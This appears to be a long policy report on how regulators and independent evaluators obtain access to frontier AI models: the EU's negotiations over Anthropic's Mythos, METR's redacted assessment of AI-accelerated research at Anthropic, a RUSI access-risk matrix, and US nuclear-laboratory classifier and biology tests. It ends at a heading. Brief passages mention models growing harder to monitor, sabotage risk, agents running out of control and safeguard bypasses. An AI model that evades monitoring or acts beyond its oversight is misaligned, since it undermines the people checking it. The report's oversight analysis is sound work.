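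Anthropic's appearance before the same committee on July 14 illustrates the problem, although that session was public. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Donny Greenberg, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said participants in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. That number is hard to use without knowing how many of the flaws were serious, how many the software's maintainers confirmed, and how many an older tool would have found. Committee members were annoyed that Anthropic had sent Greenberg instead of its head of public policy, whom they had asked for, though Greenberg may have been the better witness on technical questions.

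The main advantage of a briefing is speed, since the agency needs no secure computers or test software. In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before disclosing the incidents publicly, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. A regulator can respond to such a warning without running the model.

### What ENISA received

ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, according to Techzine. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the agency did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on September 1 with improvements in cybersecurity and biology. A Techzine source says that AISI did not receive 5.1 either, so Anthropic was not singling out the EU.

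Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is testing. If the safeguards are on, ENISA's results will probably understate what the model can do. The restriction to defensive use might also limit the tests. Searching an agency's own software for flaws is clearly defensive, but AISI's tests, in which Mythos attacked simulated company networks, are harder to classify. The public does not know whether ENISA's terms allow similar tests.

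Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets out the duties of developers, though BDM and The Next Web both link the access to it. The Commission's own evaluations fall under Article 92, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and the Commission is not publicly known to have opened one for Mythos. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration with Anthropic". ENISA seems to have joined Anthropic's programme as a partner, on terms that Anthropic negotiated, rather than as an inspector.

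### Why OpenAI made an offer first

On May 11, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos, Regnier welcomed an offer from OpenAI. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's "OpenAI for Countries" business, had written to the Commission and member states with a plan to share its defensive tools. In a Reuters story carried by KFGO, Regnier said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while he could not yet speculate about access with Anthropic. According to Schaefer, the plan covered the AI Office, businesses and governments. It included GPT-5.5-Cyber (a model for security work) and briefings by OpenAI's engineers.

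The Decoder reported that the Commission had not yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its digital policy department would use OpenAI's model, although Schaefer describes OpenAI as having already shared it. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson later said ENISA had received GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began giving GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26. If GPT-5.6-Cyber was the first OpenAI model that ENISA used, ENISA probably got access at least six weeks after OpenAI's offer.

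The Next Web contrasts the EU's five-month wait for Mythos with its one-week wait for Astra. That comparison is too favorable to OpenAI, because the company had already released Astra on September 3, while Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. The EU is not known to have tested either model before its release.

Commercial rivalry explains the timing of OpenAI's offer well, since it came days after Anthropic missed the hearing. LaCasse describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives. Rivalry explains Anthropic's reluctance less well, because Anthropic also wants European customers and was reportedly ready to offer Mythos to British banks in mid-April.

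Anthropic also had to consider the White House, which opposed wider access to Mythos because of security concerns, according to Schaefer. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the US government over military uses of its models, so it had more to lose than OpenAI by ignoring the objection. The shutdown order in June showed that the government was willing to cut off foreign users. But the White House did not stop Anthropic from giving AISI the model or making its offer to ENISA at the end of May.

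Anthropic may also have doubted that the EU was ready. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while AISI had a proven record. Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). AISI has more than 100 technical staff working on AI security alone. The EU also lacked a secure place for this work, though the Commission and its research centre plan to finish a testing platform by the end of 2026. A company worried about theft could reasonably want to know which office would hold its model and how that office would protect it. But OpenAI faced the same institutions and still made an offer, so the EU's poor preparation can explain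 why the companies acted differently only if Anthropic considered its model much more dangerous.

Prior relationships probably made some difference. AISI's access grew out of a 2023 agreement, and its experts help developers with their safeguards for free. The AI Office had held talks with developers since August 2025, but it did so as a future regulator checking their compliance, and engineers have less reason to speak freely in that setting.

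The White House's objection and the EU's lack of preparation are together the most convincing explanation for the long wait. Both concern Mythos in particular, which was more contentious than anything OpenAI was offering in May.

The delay may have harmed Europe less than the lawmakers feared. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already successfully fixing their software with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged lawmakers not to treat Mythos as the whole problem, since other new models would also change how Europe prepares for attacks. She also urged them not to forget basic security measures.

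### What financial supervisors asked for

Banks run a lot of old software. Several of the largest American banks had early access to Mythos, and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked for European institutions to have it too. In a speech on April 21, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel called on Anthropic to share the model with affected organisations so that they could all assess its uses and dangers, according to The Star's *Mythos access must be granted on level playing field, Nagel says* (2026). Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, wanted the Commission and national governments to make an official request to the company "or rather the United States". He told Becker of Reuters that banks understood the threat but could not test which of their flaws Mythos would find.

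The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro zone's biggest banks but has no authority over Anthropic, so it questioned the banks about their defences. Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory arm, said in May that a lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction". The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*, which quotes him, also reports that large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had found. Euro zone banks did not have a list of weaknesses found by Mythos.

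In July the ECB's chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, wrote to the heads of the major banks. She told them to focus on systems exposed to the internet, repair flaws faster and improve their monitoring, according to a Reuters story on Euronext. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that the banks had until October 31 to submit plans. The demand carried no fines, but The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats* notes that the ECB could use the plans to rank the banks and press the slowest.

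The ECB can learn from those plans how well banks are defended, but not what Mythos can do, since the banks had not used it. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament, Buch (2026) listed the ECB's work on AI risks, including talks with banks, inspections, an industry event on May 26 and an attack scenario that banks could use to test themselves. The letter does not mention any information from Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence that the ECB had received none, because Buch was answering a question about financial stability.

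Anthropic planned a briefing in May for the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the world's financial system. Andrew Bailey, the board's chair and governor of the Bank of England, had requested it, according to Palyekar and Parashuraman of Reuters, who cite the Financial Times. The audience was to include finance ministries and central banks, so the briefing was a way for euro zone authorities to hear from Anthropic directly. There is no public account of what Anthropic told them. A company will presumably say less about unrepaired flaws to an audience from many countries, since anyone there could leak or misuse the details.

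### The AI Office's powers

During the spring negotiations, the AI Act already required developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission about those models and to assess and reduce their risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained powers to request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists these powers, and Fortune (2026) adds that the Commission can interview company staff in an investigation. A regulation in force since August 10 sets out how developers must provide technical access and how the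 Commission will choose independent experts and protect confidential material. Developers' duties extend beyond hacking, the only subject of the US benchmark. They also cover biological and nuclear risks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". These resemble the earlier briefings, except that the Commission can now use its formal powers if an answer does not satisfy it.

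Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on August 24, each titled "Simple request for information". Virkkunen described them to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

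*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Most of the requests were probably not about safety, because Euractiv gives the same figure for questions about copyright and says that only some of the most advanced developers received the safety questions. Virkkunen did not name those developers, but she said the Commission had skipped some others because it was already in close dialogue with them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic received a formal request in August.

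By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information: how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Questions like these cover much more specific information than the Commission is known to have obtained in the spring, and companies can no longer ignore them without risk. But the companies still supply the answers themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. No fine or formal evaluation under the new powers is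 publicly known.

The AI Office will need staff to check the answers. It was adding 38 for enforcement, according to Fortune. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office "significantly underresourced" and cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office is also looking at outside help. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on placing independent evaluators inside companies. Participants will discuss, among other things, what a developer may redact from the evaluators' reports and how long it may delay publication.

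### Whether the deadline explains the offer to ENISA

Officials used the approaching deadline as a threat. Sioli reminded lawmakers on May 6 that Anthropic would soon be under her office's jurisdiction. Regnier said a few days later that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic made its offer about nine weeks before the deadline. A company that expects an order has good reason to volunteer first, because it can then negotiate the terms. Anthropic made the offer to ENISA, which cannot fine it, instead of to the AI Office, and the eventual access was for defensive use only.

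But Anthropic had known the date for at least a year, so the deadline alone can't explain why it refused in mid-May and agreed at the end of the month. By then, OpenAI had also made its offer, the Parliament had complained, and Commission officials had gone to San Francisco. Anthropic was also expanding Project Glasswing, which by mid-July included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It later admitted NATO, which has no power to fine it. Anthropic might well have invited ENISA even without the AI Act.

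With its new powers, the Commission could also do less about Mythos than about an ordinary product. Threatening to withdraw a model from the European market has little force if hardly anyone in Europe can buy it, although a fine based on global turnover is a stronger threat.

The September handover fits the theory better, since it came 39 days after the powers began and 17 days after the first formal requests. But American restrictions had also eased since June, and the Commission has not said whether its pressure made a difference. The deadline probably discouraged Anthropic from refusing permanently, but there is little evidence that it caused the offer at the end of May.

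### The five tests

Regnier described what the Commission received in the spring briefings only as "certain information", so it is unclear whether any of it was specific. ENISA's own tests of Mythos 5 could identify particular abilities and flaws, but no results are public. The questions sent in November were about specific facts, such as the number of incidents.

The Commission could check what it heard in the briefings only against other people's tests. ENISA can now run Mythos 5 itself, so it can check Anthropic's claims about that version if it knows which safeguards are on. It cannot check Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.1.

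ENISA did not receive access to Mythos until five months after Anthropic's announcement, when Anthropic had already launched a better version. However, the private warnings in July reached the Commission before the public knew of the incidents.

Those warnings were also new to the Commission. Whether the spring briefings went beyond what Anthropic and AISI had published is unknown.

The Commission asked further questions about the incidents, but no public decision depends on the briefings about Mythos or on ENISA's tests. The ECB's instructions to banks are the clearest action any European authority took because of Mythos, and they are not known to have required confidential information from Anthropic.

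## Independent evaluators as go-betweens: METR's review of Anthropic

An agency without access to a company may still learn from a go-between, which signs the developer's confidentiality terms and examines material the developer would not give a government. The best-known go-between in frontier AI is METR, based in Berkeley, California. In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its estimate, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

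### How the arrangement works

The developer and the evaluators first agree which records the evaluators can see, how they must protect those records, and what the developer can redact from the final text. The evaluators then read documents, analyse data and interview staff. They draft their findings, the developer marks its redactions, and the evaluators publish the rest.

Anthropic explained its reasons for accepting this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In October it therefore gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, with company laptops, desks and internal tools. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на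 рівні співробітників* that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, METR's staff are there by invitation.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment. It did accept free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and tokens. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR can pay its staff without Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work, so it still has something to lose by offending the company.

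When METR reviews a company's risk report, the company has largely set the question by writing the argument under review. METR has more freedom to choose the question in its own assessments, but the company still has to agree to open the relevant files.

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

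Governments mostly get the findings by reading what METR publishes. METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that it wanted its work to feed into "government risk tracking". It is a partner of AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium run by NIST. Officials can therefore ask METR's staff to explain a finding, though the staff presumably remain bound by their confidentiality terms.

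A go-between can get very deep access to a company, as METR did for its October 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. It can also make the company's silence more informative, because someone who has seen the files can confirm that an undisclosed result exists.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If the effect is large, each generation of models will follow the last more quickly, and testers and legislators will have less time to respond.

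METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They did roughly 28 person-weeks of work and held about 15 interviews.

Anthropic gave METR data that it would not normally show outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, and test scores for unreleased models. METR also saw the company's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. No government test institute is publicly known to have received comparable records from a leading developer.

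The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

The result depends on the analysts' choices. Alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The method also assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the index as it does lower down. If later points are easier to gain, the line will steepen even if research has not sped up.

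METR concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. At those rates, a year of work at Anthropic would produce between 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace, a wide range for an agency that has to plan its staffing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was the view of most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

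METR's conclusion is also narrower than some coverage suggests. An Associated Press story on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure applies to tasks with a clear goal, and much of research is deciding which goal to pursue.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with other factors probably contributing in late 2025. If the rate went from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Anthropic's staff were already using AI during the earlier period, so this does not mean that research is 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI.

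Access to unreleased models raised the estimate only a little, from the 1.7 or so that Anthropic had already published in a system card to about 1.9, but it made the estimate much harder to dismiss. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The scores of internal models undermine that argument.

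### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). These terms were broader than the redaction categories the company announced in October, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

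METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

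Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Officials should not assume, then, that the redacted material would settle the matter. That material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further. A government would need that analysis to judge whether the doubling is likely to continue.

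Anthropic's reason for the removal is serious. Records of how a leading company divides its computing power would be valuable to a competitor, and helping competitors move faster would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same reason could justify removing almost any good evidence on this subject, because evidence that research has sped up often also shows how to speed it up.

Other subjects have caused less trouble. In a pilot, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the risk of AI agents running out of control inside their companies. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four redacted anything important to the conclusions. A go-between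 probably works best on questions like these, where the answer would not help a rival build a better model.

### Checking the company's own risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models, and METR reviews the sections on automated research. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its pace.

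METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but called a speed-up of more than two "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was literally accurate but understated the speed-up, and readers of the public report alone could not have known that the company's estimate was so close to two.

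In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Whether METR's review prompted the announcement is unknown.

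In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found more basic mistakes in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

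These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than the headline estimate is. Anthropic's chief executive had been publicly calling for companies to slow down, and the company broadly agreed that its progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic had less reason to welcome a finding that its own report was misleading.

### Parliament asks for the missing pages

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). She repeated the concern about other developers and said that Anthropic could not provide either the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off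 that the company was still assessing.

Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day. He accepted that Anthropic might keep commercial secrets unpublished, but argued that this was no reason to deny the committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by December 11. Byrne's letter does not invoke the formal power of Commons committees to send for papers, and they have little practical means of punishing a refusal. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

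METR had already disclosed that a fuller version of the report existed and that its conclusions depended on the missing material, so Byrne could ask for a particular document instead of for information in general. Neither letter includes the option of letting AISI staff, who already work with Anthropic's unreleased models, read the full report and advise the committee. That would meet some of the committee's need while giving few more people access to it.

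No agency is publicly known to have based a decision on METR's assessment in the month since it was published. The committee's correspondence comes closest to official use, and so far it has led only to a refusal and a second request.

### The RUSI matrix of access and risk

The more people can read confidential information, the more ways it can leak. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

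*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposes a way to match security precautions to the type of access. The three wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their matrix gives an indicative severity rating to each of seven security risks for six types of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The ratings help determine which technical, procedural or contractual controls to use and whether the developer or the evaluator is responsible for them.

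The row below applies this approach to evaluators, such as METR's, who can read but not change a company's training and test data. The severity ratings are illustrative and are not RUSI's.

| Risk | How it could happen | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the model's weights | Low: the data do not contain them |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival uses the records to build a similar model | High |
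| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its data | Low: access is read-only |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Test results reveal weak safeguards | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator stores a file on an open server | High |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses an evaluator's login | High |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the project ends | Medium |

Company laptops and offices reduce the risk of accidental exposure, and the company can close the accounts when the work finishes. Neither measure stops a rival from learning from a published report, so the risk of capability reconstruction is the strongest reason for redaction. It is a much stronger reason to withhold evidence from the public than from a few officials who would read it under the same controls as METR. However, RUSI's framework does not cover government regulators, and sharing evidence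 with a government would add other risks, such as its release through freedom-of-information requests.

The matrix rates the danger of giving access to a model but not the danger of leaving it unexamined. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. But Hurel and colleagues note that strict limits have kept independent researchers from doing meaningful tests. A shared list of precautions would make it harder for a developer to refuse access by citing general security concerns.

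### Who should choose the assessor

Companies currently decide which independent evaluators to give access to. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was among the companies that pledged in a White House accord to use external auditors or evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they chose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given the work of AISI and CAISI, but the objection applies to METR.

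A company can bias the result by choosing its assessor, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose honest assessors would put Anthropic's speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3, with every value equally likely. An assessor chosen at random would give 2.15 on average. A company that can predict the views of five assessors and hires the one with the lowest estimate would get about 1.6 on average.

The proposed clearinghouse would remove this choice. It would be a federal body that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from developers that opt in, and assigns an auditor to each job. The fees would pay for the audits without making an auditor's income depend on pleasing a particular client. The weakness is that a developer with something to hide could choose not to opt in.

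Another difficulty is that a federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressures as other federal agencies. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened those agencies' independence and expertise, which is why it would have private auditors do the testing, with Congress setting the government's role. The White House's treatment of CAISI in 2026 also shows how quickly an administration can sideline a technical office.

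The other proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists, would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess models under Executive Order 14409. These non-profit laboratories, such as the MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government. Their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

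That removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so centres appointed by the department would be checking the judgement of one of its own agencies. They would be well placed to catch a technical error but less well placed to publicise a disagreement. Adding an assessor would also cost money and take up part of a 30-day review. According to the proposal, the cost is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

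Both proposals need skilled people. Assessing five developers four times a year, each time on the scale of METR's assessment, would occupy about 12 full-time evaluators. That is a small number, but few people can judge a frontier company's training data, and the companies compete to hire them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

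### The five tests

METR's public findings are specific. The main estimate comes with a range, a period and a type of task, and the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports identify particular errors. But the findings don't include the evidence on bottlenecks, which would help officials predict what comes next.

METR could check Anthropic's claims against internal data that officials do not have. Officials can repeat part of the benchmark analysis with public models, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest. METR's record of criticising Anthropic is a reason to do so.

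METR published its assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic. But the correction to the August risk report took almost three months, and a government could have relied on the original wording in that time.

The results from unreleased models and the comparison with the private risk report were new to the public, and probably to most agencies. AISI and CAISI may have known some of this from their own dealings with Anthropic.

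Anthropic appears to have acted on METR's criticism of its February report. The Commons committee used the November assessment to ask for more, but no government is known to have changed a policy, a test or a deadline because of it.

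## US nuclear laboratories' tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, got to test Anthropic's models because it had classified knowledge the company needed. Much of what separates a harmless answer about nuclear weapons from a dangerous one is classified, so a developer's staff can't reliably tell which kind their model is giving, and outside physicists who do know are not free to tell them. The government, in turn, doesn't have the developer's unreleased models or any record of what users ask.

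According to the o1 system card, OpenAI used no classified information in its nuclear tests of the model, so it could not properly assess some steps in making a weapon. The company believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but said that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department's involvement.

### Testing Claude in a top secret setting

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Amazon's cloud business helped prepare the model for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

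The pilot also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic had already released both models when it disclosed the work in November 2024, and it withheld the findings because they were sensitive. It is unclear how many later models NNSA tested before their release.

### Turning secrets into a filter

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. NNSA drew up a list of indicators that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Such a list is sensitive because it also reveals something about what matters in a weapon. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

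Testing the classifier was harder, because NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated test prompts from NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. Anthropic, which announced the classifier in August 2025, said that overcoming the differences between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

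In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

The test contained only about 80 benign prompts, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the errors made up 3.8% of all prompts but 5.2% of the harmful ones. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful, which leaves about 80 benign ones in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still classify all 80 correctly about one time in 20.

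### What the rates mean for a million conversations

Suppose the classifier reads a million conversations, ten of them dangerous. If those ten resemble the test prompts, it will catch 9.5 of them on average, with about a 41% chance of missing at least one. Someone who deliberately disguises a request would be harder to catch. How useful the flags are depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

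| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | All |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |

The last row is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, since questions about recipes or spreadsheets rarely resemble weapons research. If only 1,000 of the million conversations concern nuclear subjects, and only those can set off the classifier, a 3.7% false-alarm rate produces about 37 false alarms, and one flag in five is real. Human reviewers could handle that many. But to show with invented prompts that the rate is as low as 0.001%, Anthropic would have to test about 300,000 benign ones with no false alarms.

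Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when the Middle East was in the news. A second step, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. The announcement says that the classifier works well on real traffic but doesn't give its detection or false-alarm rate there.

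Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a good argument against the concern that Claude could recite a secret design. It is weaker against the concern that Claude could gather scattered public facts and correct a user's mistakes, which doesn't require any secrets. NNSA's test results might show how much of this help Claude can give, but they aren't public. The classifier's existence doesn't show that NNSA found something alarming, because Anthropic had reason to build one as a precaution.

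### The Los Alamos biology study

OpenAI's work with the national laboratories began with biology. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help people with practical laboratory work. In earlier written tests, Los Alamos researchers had found that ChatGPT-4 gave a "mild uplift" in information that could lead to a biological threat.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports the results of a test in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day task. They had to insert a piece of DNA into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five people had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Each person could try twice.

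On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the o1 group finished the task. After both attempts, three people in the internet group had finished, two with the protein confirmed by laboratory analysis, and four in the o1 group had finished, three with it confirmed. If o1 made no difference, the o1 group would still lead by at least one finisher half the time by chance. The first-attempt result is more suggestive of a benefit from o1, but chance would produce a lead that large about a quarter of the time. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which made the task easier for both groups than it would be for someone working alone.

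The team first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Using o1 with its "deep research" mode seemed to solve that problem, though people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. They also conclude that such experiments take too long to repeat for every new model, and propose using a few large experiments to design faster automated tests.

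### OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer

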